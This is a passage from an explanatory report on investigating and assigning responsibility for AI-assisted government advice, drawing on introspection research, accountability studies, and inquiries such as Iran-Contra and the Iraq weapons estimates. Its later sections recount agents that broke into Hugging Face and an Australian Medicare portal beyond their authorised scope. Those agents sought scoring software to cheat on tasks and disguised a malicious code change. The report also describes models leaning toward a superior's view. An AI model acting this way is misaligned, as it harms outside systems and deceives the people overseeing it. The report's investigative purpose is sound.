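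The 1977 studies are more open to dispute. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better. They also accepted that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that a student who credited their mother's detergent may have named a more important cause than the word pair. Critics later reanalysed a related study by Nisbett and another colleague, and found clear evidence that people did have some access to the causes of their judgements. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) noted that the 1977 article was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, yet no experimental programme was continuing its work.

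#### From stockings to sanctions

None of these experiments closely resembles policy advice. Shoppers and students made quick choices with nothing at stake, and they didn't know anyone would ask for reasons. A desk officer may spend days on the port cables and write out the argument before settling on a recommendation, so the written reasons can help produce the advice. Error rates from the experiments therefore can't be applied to memos.

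Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is more useful here than their percentages. They expected people to report an influence accurately when it is both noticeable and a plausible cause. The assistant secretary's preference meets both conditions, so a human officer would probably know that it had mattered, and the greater danger is that they would rather not write it down. But the order in which a briefing lists the options is neither noticeable nor a plausible cause, so an officer could be swayed by it and sincerely deny it, as the shoppers did.

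Extra time for thought helps only a little. In the face experiment, participants noticed more switches when they could look for as long as they liked, but even then, with faces that looked quite different, they immediately caught no more than 27%.

### Whether AI should meet a higher standard

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) use this kind of evidence to argue against a double standard between algorithms and people. They note that even trained professionals have hidden biases, citing a review that found prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors similarly. Yet governments accept a judge's written reasons without asking what happened in the judge's brain.

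Zerilli and colleagues base their alternative on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which explains behaviour by beliefs and desires instead of by mechanism. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house, those reasons explain her choice well, and better than a list of her brain states would. Zerilli and colleagues want explanations of algorithmic decisions to work at the same level, for example by indicating how much each factor counted or what would have changed the result. An insurer's system might show a driver that they would have qualified for the cheapest rate by doing no more than 10% of their driving at night.

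In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, the philosopher Hill reduces that argument to two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as a human decision maker, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent. The second premise is doubtful even if the first is true. An auditor who finds that two departments keep equally poor accounts can reasonably ask both to improve, and ask more of the one that could improve more easily.

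Philosophers who defend a double standard make a similar argument. They think decisions with serious consequences should be as transparent as is feasible with reasonable effort, and that people can often examine an algorithm's design when they can't examine a brain's. Their example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. Investigators needed to know that the aircraft's stability software relied heavily on a single sensor, which had failed. An explanation that the software "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down would have left that out. People choose how to build such a system, so they bear more responsibility for its design than for the design of anyone's brain.

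This argument applies only partly to a language model. Nobody can inspect billions of weights and find the equivalent of a faulty sensor, but people can inspect parts of the system around the model, and some of those parts can fail in much the same way. If a search tool passed along only the first page of each cable, saying that "the model believed the ownership reports" would be as unhelpful as the claim about the aircraft's beliefs.

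Defenders of a double standard also argue that some systems can't be described in terms of beliefs at all. An image classifier may depend on a combination of pixel values that matches no human concept, and a simplified description of it may be inaccurate. This is less of a problem for a model that writes about ships and shareholders. Dennett holds that describing a system's beliefs and desires is justified only if the description predicts its behaviour. In the invented audit, "it leans toward what the superior wants" predicted the model's behaviour well, while "it recommended sanctions because of the cables" predicted it badly, though both were about equally easy to understand.

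The explanations that Zerilli and colleagues recommend also come from testing a system rather than asking it to describe itself. In their example, a driver learns what would have changed the result. The equivalent for the port memo is the finding that removing the line about the assistant secretary made sanctions much less likely. Someone could therefore accept Zerilli and colleagues' whole argument and still refuse to rely on the model's stated rationale.

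Zerilli and colleagues' reply to another objection is less convincing when applied to language models. Critics had suggested that algorithms need closer scrutiny because nobody can punish them. Zerilli and colleagues answered that punishment exists to counter bad motives, which machines don't have. But language models tend to agree with their users, so their advice can lean toward the boss's view without any motive.

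Part of the disagreement may arise because people wrongly believe they understand how humans decide. Emma Young (2022), a science writer, describes work by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think this belief leads the public to demand more explanation from algorithms. That is a good reason to be more sceptical of human advisers, but not to skip a test on the model that would take an afternoon.

### Expecting to be questioned

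Unlike the shoppers, advisers usually know in advance that they will have to explain themselves. Lerner and Tetlock's (1999) research review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, supports the point Deeks takes from Tetlock, that people are more self-critical when they don't know their audience's views. But when people are asked to explain themselves only after they have committed to a position, they tend to defend what they have already said.

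Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested both reactions in one experiment, along with the tendency of people who haven't yet committed to a position to move toward an audience's known views.

The timing of accountability can also affect accuracy. In *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, subjects read strangers' answers to a personality test and predicted how those strangers would behave. Some learned beforehand that they would have to justify their predictions, some learned only after reading the answers, and some stayed anonymous. Those who knew beforehand predicted more accurately than the other two groups, and their confidence better matched their accuracy.

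Later work broadly supports the idea that accountability makes people try harder. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* covers 266 experiments, and their most common finding was that accountable people took longer to decide. Most tested students or other volunteers in a laboratory, but Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University, describes an experiment that included professional regulators. Accountability improved the regulators' recall and kept them from giving too much weight to whatever they had read last.

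Accountability can also make judgement worse. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on intelligence analysis, list studies in which it made people more defensive, more attached to failing projects and more easily distracted by weak evidence. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. The forms that do improve it require an audience that people respect and whose views they don't know, and no pressure to defend past statements.

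Tetlock and Mellers also warn that if agencies judge analysts by the rigour of their methods, analysts may put their effort into looking rigorous. A language model makes this much easier, because it can add a paragraph on alternatives in seconds.

#### What could do the same for a model

A human adviser works harder because they expect questions later and care how those questions turn out. A model's answer depends on its weights and the text it receives, so an inquiry six months later can't affect it. The officer could add a sentence to the prompt saying that a panel with unknown views will examine the memo. That might produce a more balanced memo, since any instruction can change the output, but someone would have to run the prompt with and without that sentence to find out whether the recommendation changed or the model only added caveats.

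Training is a closer parallel, because developers adjust a model's weights in response to people's judgements. But if raters prefer answers that agree with them, training rewards the conformity that Tetlock and colleagues saw in people who knew their audience's views.

The officer does have one advantage over someone briefing a human adviser, because the officer fully controls what the prompt discloses. The officer can leave out what the assistant secretary said at Monday's meeting, whereas a diplomat who heard it can't forget it. *Accountability*, a summary of a 1985 paper by Tetlock, notes his interest in a method called multiple advocacy, in which people from different parts of an organisation argue for competing policies while its leaders keep their own views to themselves. A department could imitate this by having the model argue for sanctions, for a formal warning and for doing nothing,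 in separate conversations that don't mention anyone's preference.

The research applies most directly to the officer. Officers who know before they open the chatbot that someone will question them about the cables have a reason to read them. If someone questions them only after the policy fails, they are more likely to defend the memo.

### Human and model as sources of reasons

The table compares what an investigator can do with a human adviser and with a model, assuming the department has kept a complete log and the same version of the model.

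| What the investigator wants to do | Human adviser | Preserved model |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the reasons again | The same person answers from memory, which may be incomplete or self-serving | The model generates a new answer from the question and the transcript, with no memory of the consultation |
| Deter a false answer | Discipline or prosecution is possible | There is nothing to threaten it with |
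| Check the answer | Letters, calendars, drafts and colleagues | The log, and the officer who used the model |
| Repeat the decision with one fact changed | Impossible, because the adviser now knows what happened | Possible, hundreds of times |
| Rely on the same reason next time | Colleagues can object if the adviser is inconsistent | Another run may give a different reason |

The students in the word-pair study remembered the pairs well but misjudged their effect. An investigator can therefore learn more by asking a human adviser what they read, whom they spoke to and when they first heard the assistant secretary's view than by asking why they chose sanctions. The adviser may recall a phone call that no file records. A model can't add such facts about the consultation, because anything it gets right must come from the transcript or its training.

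The threat of punishment discourages lies, but it doesn't help when an adviser is sincerely mistaken about their own reasons. Outside evidence, such as the emails and memos in the census case, can expose both lies and honest mistakes. Colleagues can too, because each of them saw events separately. Running one model five more times doesn't produce five independent accounts, because the runs share the same weights and will tend to share the same faults.

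The main advantage of a model is that an investigator can run it many times on the same task. A department could try a similar test with people by giving the 14 cables to a group of officers and telling only half of them about the assistant secretary's preference. But the invented audit needed 200 runs, and no department could spare 200 officers for one memo. The result would also describe officers in general, as the stocking study described shoppers in general, rather than the officer who gave the advice. With a model, the investigator can test the same system that gave the advice, although this still doesn't show what caused one particular answer.

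#### If models' rationales became faithful

Suppose developers built a model whose stated rationales were always faithful, and researchers could verify this. The assistant secretary would then have learned from the port memo that the advice depended partly on their own preference. An inquiry would have less need to rerun the prompt, and the model's inability to remember the consultation would matter less, because the original memo would already contain the explanation. The model would be a better source of explanations than a human adviser, who may be unable to identify an influence or unwilling to admit it.

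Even if the model's rationale were faithful, most of the other differences between the model and a human adviser would remain. The rationale could still be a bad argument, and it couldn't include a cable that the officer never supplied. The model would still have no duty to answer and nothing to lose. An officer reprimanded for missing two embassy reports will probably read the next ones more carefully, but the model will handle the same prompt the same way until somebody changes the model or its instructions.

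## Conducting an inquiry after advice has failed

Officers can learn from a failed recommendation only if someone works out what went wrong. A superior can often do this in an afternoon, but after a serious failure, governments hold an after-action inquiry run by people who had no part in the advice. Inquiries into human advice have relied heavily on messages and notes that their writers never expected an outsider to read. In August 2026, three researchers published an early inquiry into the conduct of AI agents, and they had far more material than they could read.

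### The steps of an inquiry

Someone first has to appoint the investigators and decide which questions they may answer. These terms of reference can limit an inquiry more than any missing document. The investigators then work through five steps:

1. Secure the evidence. They tell everyone involved to stop deleting files, copy what exists (including backups) and look for gaps. Routine deletion carries on until somebody stops it, so a few weeks' delay can cost them the most useful records.
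2. Build a timeline. They put the documents, messages and meetings in order, convert all the times to one time zone, and note who had received which information by each date.
3. Question witnesses. They read the documents first, so that they notice when an answer conflicts with them, and they interview people separately.
4. Compare the stated reasons with what was known. They ask whether the evidence available on the day supported the advice, and whether the adviser seems to have had other reasons.
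5. Publish the findings. They let the people they criticise respond, agree with the government on what must stay secret, and release the rest.

In practice, investigators go back and forth between these steps. A witness may mention a phone call that leads to another set of notes, and a new document may be a reason to interview someone again.

### Iran-Contra and the deleted messages

In November 1986 Americans learned that their government had secretly sold weapons to Iran, partly to try to free American hostages in Lebanon. National Security Council staff had used some of the profits to support the Contras, a rebel army in Nicaragua, although Congress had cut off military aid to them. On 1 December President Reagan appointed a three-member board to investigate the council's role. The board became known as the Tower Commission, after its chairman, the former senator John Tower.

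The commission couldn't compel anyone to testify. The two men who knew the most, the national security adviser John Poindexter and his staff member Oliver North, refused to speak to it. In late November, Poindexter had also deleted more than 5,000 of his messages from the White House's internal e-mail system, and North more than 700 of his. But the White House's computer staff made regular backup tapes, and tapes from before the deletions had survived. The commission obtained the messages late in its work and took extra time to use them.

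The messages were informal notes between colleagues who trusted each other, so they revealed who knew what. In May 1986, for example, North told Poindexter that he had no idea what the chief of staff, Donald Regan, knew about his "private U.S. operation". Poindexter replied that Regan knew very little, which was just as well. Officials would be unlikely to write that in a formal memo. The formal papers showed the commission how the advice had reached Reagan. On a January 1986 memo that recommended selling the arms, Poindexter had written that he briefed the president orally from it.

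Testimony was much less reliable. The commission wanted to know whether Reagan had approved an Israeli shipment of American arms to Iran in August 1985 before it took place. In January 1987 he told the commission he had. In February, after going over the matter with Regan, he said he hadn't. He then wrote that he had let others' recollections influence him and that the truth was "I don't remember—period". The commission concluded that he had most likely approved the shipment in advance, but had no document that settled the question.

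The Tower Commission published its report on 26 February 1987, less than three months after its appointment. It established the outline of the arms sales to Iran and how the National Security Council staff had bypassed the normal review of policy. It couldn't trace all the money, and it found no evidence that Reagan knew some of it had gone to the Contras. Donald Regan, the White House chief of staff, resigned the next day.

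Congress later got North and Poindexter to testify by granting them immunity, so prosecutors couldn't use what they said against them. Juries convicted both men, but appeals courts overturned the convictions because the televised testimony might have influenced witnesses at the trials. An inquiry that compels people to explain themselves can therefore make it harder to punish them.

### Iraq's weapons and the October 2002 estimate

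The inquiries into Iraq's weapons started with much better records. In October 2002, shortly before Congress voted to authorise war, the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment they had written in about three weeks. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion in March 2003, search teams found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

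The estimate also recorded dissents. The State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that the evidence didn't make a compelling case for a revived nuclear programme. The bureau and the Energy Department both doubted that the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium, and thought they were more likely for artillery rockets. Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq was developing drones mainly to spread germs. These notes were valuable to investigators because they were written before the war. They showed that experts had read the evidence differently, and with them on record, nobody could invent a dissent after the majority turned out to be wrong.

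The Senate Intelligence Committee's staff compared the estimate's main judgements with the reports behind them and interviewed more than 200 people. In July 2004 the committee concluded that most of those judgements either overstated the underlying intelligence or lacked support in it. It also criticised the unclassified version that the agencies had published, which left out many of the caveats and the names of the agencies that disagreed.

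Ordinary e-mail was useful here too. Much of the case that Iraq had biological weapons came from an Iraqi informant in Germany, code-named Curveball. An American official who had met him wrote to the CIA with doubts just before Secretary of State Colin Powell used the claims at the United Nations. A CIA colleague replied that the war was going to happen regardless of what Curveball had said. That attitude did not appear in the estimate, and the colleague might not have admitted to it in an interview.

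President Bush appointed a second inquiry in February 2004, led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb. By the time it reported in March 2005, it could compare the estimate with the final results of the weapons search. It called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgements. It also read the president's daily intelligence briefs, which the Senate committee had not seen, and found them more alarmist and less nuanced than the estimate.

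Both American inquiries reported finding no evidence that political pressure had changed analysts' judgements, though some Democratic senators disagreed. Silberman and Robb's commission added that the atmosphere hadn't encouraged scepticism. The finding about pressure depended heavily on what analysts told investigators. Analysts would probably remember an official ordering them to change a conclusion, but Nisbett and Wilson's research on how poorly people identify what influences their choices suggests that analysts might not notice a general expectation of war affecting how they read a report.

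Britain's inquiry, led by the retired civil servant John Chilcot, took seven years. It worked mainly from British papers and intelligence assessments, with the American estimate as background, and published many of the documents with its report in July 2016. One was a private note from July 2002 in which Prime Minister Tony Blair told Bush, "I will be with you, whatever". Historians can argue about what "whatever" committed him to, but they know he wrote it eight months before the invasion. In March 2003 Blair confirmed to his attorney general that Iraq had breached its obligations, which was essential to the legal case for war. Chilcot couldn't establish the precise grounds for Blair's decision because there was no record of them.

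| Inquiry | Time taken | Main limits | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate committee | June 2003 to July 2004 | No access to the president's daily briefs, and no findings until 2008 on how political leaders had used the intelligence | The CIA's director had announced his resignation a month earlier, citing personal reasons |
| Silberman-Robb commission | February 2004 to March 2005 | No authority to examine how political leaders had used the intelligence | The White House endorsed 70 of its 74 recommendations |
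| Chilcot inquiry | July 2009 to July 2016 | No power to compel witnesses or take evidence on oath | Parliament rejected a motion for a further investigation of Blair's statements by 439 votes to 70 |

Most analysts faced no consequences. The Washington Post reported in 2005 that two army analysts who had misjudged the aluminium tubes had received performance awards in each of the previous three years. The inquiries had more effect on procedure. Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets standards for sourcing and for considering alternatives, partly in response to the failures the inquiries described.

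Chilcot's inquiry lasted so long partly because officials argued over whether it could publish Blair's notes to Bush, and because it gave everyone it criticised a chance to respond. These delays made the report more complete and fairer, but Blair had been out of office for nine years when it appeared.

### An inquiry into the conduct of AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents are models that carry out tasks by operating other software, and OpenAI was testing these agents on a set of hacking exercises. Researchers from the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research then investigated the incident. Their inquiry examined the agents' conduct, since nobody had asked them for policy advice, but it is relevant to advice because the investigators had to use saved text to work out which agents had done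 what, and why.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

#### Access and evidence

After the Hugging Face incident, METR wanted outside investigators of such incidents to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months.

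OpenAI invited the three researchers for two days, then twice more, for a total of six days between late July and mid-August. They could study the logs only in its offices, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, which republished a New York Times report. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and could ask for data, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, so the researchers couldn't run counterfactual tests on it.

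The terms of reference were seven questions, including one OpenAI had added about whether the hacking exercises had contributed to the behaviour. The researchers agreed not to cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI had responded.

The researchers found a good way to check whether OpenAI had given them enough evidence. OpenAI initially supplied about 285 transcripts, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers took 100 random messages from the agents' shared message board and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

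OpenAI then searched more broadly and supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had. This time they could trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to a specific action, and they believed they had identified the agent behind six more. The fuller set substantially changed their understanding. Cotra told the New York Times that they did not learn about the complex way the agents had organised themselves until their last day in the building.

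Building the timeline was also difficult, because the transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The researchers found moments when an agent had checked the time and used those to estimate the rest. In a test on known times, half of their estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

#### Who read the transcripts

The final set contained about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so three people couldn't have read them in six days. They had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and read selected excerpts themselves. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, which were also hard to check. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack.

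Wijk and colleagues describe several mistakes by analysis agents. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent in the attack used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers had a second analysis agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

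Wijk told the New York Times that the AI analysis was "very credulous". The researchers noticed no deliberate lies in it but weren't confident that they would have noticed them. Some of the transcripts were also unreliable records of what the agents had done.

#### How the researchers inferred motives

The researchers wanted to know why the agents had joined the attack, so they had AI analysis agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and label every motive each one expressed.

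| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about or reaching the software that would score their task | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

According to the analysis, about 60% of the agents were mainly looking for the scoring software, and about 30% for solutions or other attempts. This revised OpenAI's first public account, which said that its agents broke in to steal solutions. But the researchers had no time to check the labels carefully, and they thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The evidence that the agents wanted to cheat on their tasks is therefore stronger than the evidence about which motive was more common.

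These labels came from chains of thought, which can leave out what influenced a model. Investigators could still partly check the labels against what the agents did. If an agent wrote that it wanted the scoring code and then spent hours searching for it, its actions supported its stated motive. A model that writes a policy memo usually takes no further action, so an investigator has much less to compare with the model's stated reasons.

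The transcripts gave clearer evidence of what the agents knew. Many had written that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, and one noted that the user "only authorizes target server". A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

#### Redactions, gaps and independence

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited the researchers to 30 verbatim excerpts from the chains of thought, so they paraphrased some of the more than 100 excerpts in their private version. It also removed details about how the main model was trained and used. The researchers state at the top of the report that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They took no payment, but they acknowledge that worry about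 discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions.

The three investigators couldn't determine why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The period OpenAI had set for the investigation ended on 13 July, but agents later compromised more of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, where one of the investigators works, told the New York Times that this later episode was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, objected to the limits on access. She pointed out that investigators get access to nuclear and aviation systems, whose makers also have intellectual property to protect.

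These are serious objections. An official under investigation would never get to choose the dates, select the first documents and edit the report. Even so, the outsiders showed that the first set of transcripts was inadequate, obtained a better one and published criticisms of their own methods. Their account is good evidence about the week it covers, but it can't serve as an assessment of OpenAI's conduct, because they were never allowed to examine that.

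Later agreements suggest that companies will keep some of this control. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations to assess its models and safeguards. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) says that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can speak to. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can't ask Apollo for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions weaken its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. An after-action inquiry on those terms would have trouble using testimony that contradicted the company.

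### What ordinary e-mail revealed about the Medicare breach

Because of the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed its agents' earlier activity and found that one had broken into an Australian government website in June. While researching medical spending, the agent had obtained non-public files from a statistics portal run for Medicare, the national health insurance programme. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. This case again concerns an agent's conduct, but Australians mostly wanted to know why people had taken so long to tell the government.

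On 23 November 2026 the minister responsible for the agency that runs Medicare gave parliament almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages, after a request from a senator. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, used them to construct a timeline, which allows a rough division of the delay:

| Period in 2026 | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI's security team documented the breach internally |
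| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI e-mailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | The minister's staff told the prime minister's office |

OpenAI was therefore responsible for about 83 of the 92 days, and the government for the other nine. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that "it took until September 10 before there was any notification at all", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The e-mails also show that OpenAI had written to an inbox for security tips from the public at 2:42 in the morning, and that the agency's staff found the message almost 36 hours later in a daily check. A weekend passed before they started to test whether the weakness was real. They confirmed it on 15 September, rated its impact as low, and took the portal offline that evening.

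Private messages also show what worried officials. On 18 September a member of the minister's staff asked whether OpenAI was going to publicise the breach. The agency's security chief later texted that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about it without mutual agreement. The next day, someone in the minister's office asked him whether the agency had involved Australia's AI Safety Institute. It had not, and the staffer suggested doing so on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". Officials who expect questions adjust their behaviour, as Bovens's account of accountability predicts, although these officials began to expect them rather late.

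The government's files didn't show why OpenAI had waited, so the explanation had to come from a witness. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI hadn't sent the e-mail. His explanation is plausible, but investigators would need OpenAI's internal messages from August to test it. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, relaying a Guardian Australia report, notes that OpenAI's chief executive met the deputy prime minister on 1 September and didn't raise the matter.

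Kwon's evidence also needed checking on a smaller point. When a member of parliament asked whether OpenAI's staff had used AI to write the notification e-mail, Kwon said he didn't think so but would confirm. Days later Guardian Australia, citing a source familiar with the incident, reported that staff had used AI for some of the wording and formatting, and that people had checked the final text. Kwon may not have known, since other people wrote the e-mail. A saved draft history would have shown whether staff had used AI, without relying on his account.

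Accounts differ even on the date of the breach. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) gives 18 June, and Information Age gives 19 June. Both are probably right, because the agent got in at about 4 or 5 a.m. in eastern Australia, when it was still the previous day in San Francisco. An investigator who mixed up the time zones could put events in the wrong order.

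By the time parliament received the papers, OpenAI had apologised, and the government had set up a task force and was planning AI safety legislation for 2027.

### Investigating the port memo

An inquiry into the port memo would be much smaller. The investigator has one consultation, 14 cables and a memo, and can read all of it in person within a day or two. Assuming a complete log, the work divides as follows:

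| Step | What the log provides | What needs the desk officer or another witness |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the evidence | The full exchange, with a hash chain to reveal later changes | Whether the officer also used another chatbot, took notes or discussed the port by phone |
| Build a timeline | When the officer sent the prompt, received each answer and changed the text | When the officer first heard the assistant secretary's view and began to favour sanctions |
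| Question witnesses | The basis for precise questions, but no testimony, because a model's later answers are new text | Everything |
| Compare reasons with what was known | Whether the 14 cables supported the memo, and the prompt for a counterfactual test | Why the officer chose those cables, whether they read them, and why they strengthened the wording |
| Publish findings | Text to quote, once officials have removed secrets | The officer's reply to any criticism |

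The investigator can compare the cables with the model's argument without speaking to anyone. If the model misread the third cable, for example, the log contains both the cable and the misreading. The investigator should also look at the cables the officer left out, which the department's archive will still have. The investigator can't tell from the log why they were left out. The officer may have searched for the operator's name and missed cables that spelled it differently, or may have left out the ones that complicated the case for sanctions.

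To check whether the log is complete, the investigator could adapt the method Wijk and colleagues used on their transcripts and try to trace each argument in the final memo to the cables, the model's answers or an earlier draft. The investigator can then ask about any argument with no source in the log, which might be the officer's own or might have come from a colleague or a chatbot on the officer's phone.

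The investigator should read the log before the interview, but hear the officer's own account before producing the log and asking about any differences. Reagan's changing answers illustrate how easily a witness can replace a memory with someone else's account, and an officer who has just reread the exchange may replace a memory with the log in the same way. The investigator should interview the assistant secretary separately, preferably before the two officials have discussed what happened.

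Suppose the officer explains that they changed "consider sanctions if the ownership reports prove accurate" to "impose sanctions" because a colleague at the embassy had confirmed the reports by phone that afternoon. If the colleague agrees and the phone records show a call, the stronger wording was reasonable, although the memo should have mentioned the call. If the colleague doesn't remember the call, the officer's explanation looks post hoc. An investigator with only the log would have seen the same edit in both cases and might well have assumed the worse explanation.

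If the officer has left the department and won't testify, the investigator can still report what the cables supported, what the model wrote and when the wording changed. The investigator would have to record the reason for the change as unknown in the findings.

Published findings should state the basis for each conclusion. In this case the investigator could write that the log shows the wording was changed, that the officer and the colleague both describe a phone call, and that in the department's test the model was more likely to recommend sanctions when it was given the assistant secretary's preference. The investigator should add that nobody can establish whether that preference changed this memo.

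## Holding people responsible for advice a model wrote

Once an inquiry has published its findings, the department has to decide whether anyone should face consequences for the port memo. Accountability in Bovens's sense requires that whoever is held to account can face consequences, and a penalty can't deprive a model of anything. Withdrawing the model would be more like recalling a faulty car than punishing a driver. Any penalty therefore has to fall on the people and organisations that supplied the model, used it or acted on its advice.

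### Who can answer, and for what

| Who | What they controlled in the port case | What can happen to them |
|---|---|---|
| The desk officer | The choice of cables, the prompt and the edits | A reprimand, a poor evaluation, or suspension or dismissal for misconduct |
| The assistant secretary | Whether to accept the recommendation, and what to ask first | Dismissal by the president, or public questioning by Congress |
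| The State Department | Approval of the tool, its standing instructions, staff training and logging | Hearings, budget cuts, new legal duties or published criticism |
| The vendor | The model's training, the versions on offer and how long it keeps data | Lost payment, a cancelled contract or a ban on new government contracts |

In practice, these penalties are weaker than they look. Departments discipline staff for lying or breaking rules, but rarely for honest advice that turned out badly, and with good reason, since officers who feared punishment for bad outcomes would stop recommending anything risky. A president who likes the sanctions policy won't dismiss the assistant secretary over it. Budget cuts mostly hurt people who had nothing to do with the memo. A vendor normally promises a working service rather than sound foreign policy, and warns customers to check the output.

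Each of them can also blame someone else. The officer can say that the department approved the tool, the department can say that the officer was supposed to check the answer, and the vendor can cite its warning. A fair starting point is to hold people responsible for what they controlled. The officer did not control how the model was trained, but did type the line about the assistant secretary.

### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

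In May 2025 a commission led by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report that criticised the country's food supply, pesticides and prescription drugs. Kennedy said it used "gold-standard" science. Reporters at the news outlet NOTUS spent five days checking its 522 citations, according to Gizmodo. *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist*, their article, identified seven invented studies, with confirmation from supposed authors. PolitiFact also counted seven faulty citations, but classed four as invented titles and three as papers whose findings the report had misrepresented.

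The White House posted a corrected version of the report on 29 May. Kennard and Manto (2025), in *'Make America Healthy Again' Report Cites Nonexistent Studies*, report that it replaced five of the invented studies with completely different references and two with real work by the same researchers. The press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, blamed "formatting issues" and said they didn't negate the report's substance. Her defence implies, probably unintentionally, that the report's claims never depended on the invented studies and that the replacements only justify those claims after the fact.

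PolitiFact called generative AI a likely cause of the errors, but the White House didn't confirm that AI was used, and Leavitt referred questions about it to the health department. People invented references long before chatbots existed, so the errors alone don't prove AI was used. Saved prompts or a draft history might have shown whether it was.

Leavitt also expressed "complete confidence" in Kennedy and his commission, so the most senior person responsible faced no immediate penalty from his superior. The burden fell on reporters, who did the checking that the commission should have done, and on researchers, who had to deny writing papers that carried their names.

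### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

The record is much clearer in Australia's case. In December 2024, the employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to check whether the computer system behind automated welfare penalties worked as intended. The government paid about A$440,000 for the 237-page report, which Deloitte delivered in July 2025.

Chris Rudge, who researches welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that Deloitte's report cited a book he had never heard of, supposedly by his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford. He concluded that it was "either hallucinated by AI or the world’s best kept secret", according to *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, an Associated Press story carried by Castanet. He found up to 20 errors and alerted the press. The most serious was an invented quotation from a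 judge, because the report was in effect an audit of whether the department was following the law.

In a letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) explained that the employment department had agreed to a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing computer code. Deloitte's staff had also used AI for two tasks the firm called "publishing related": shortening a summary of a court case, and completing and formatting the citations. All of them had training in responsible AI use, and the firm's rules required them to review the output. Their review corrected some errors but missed others.

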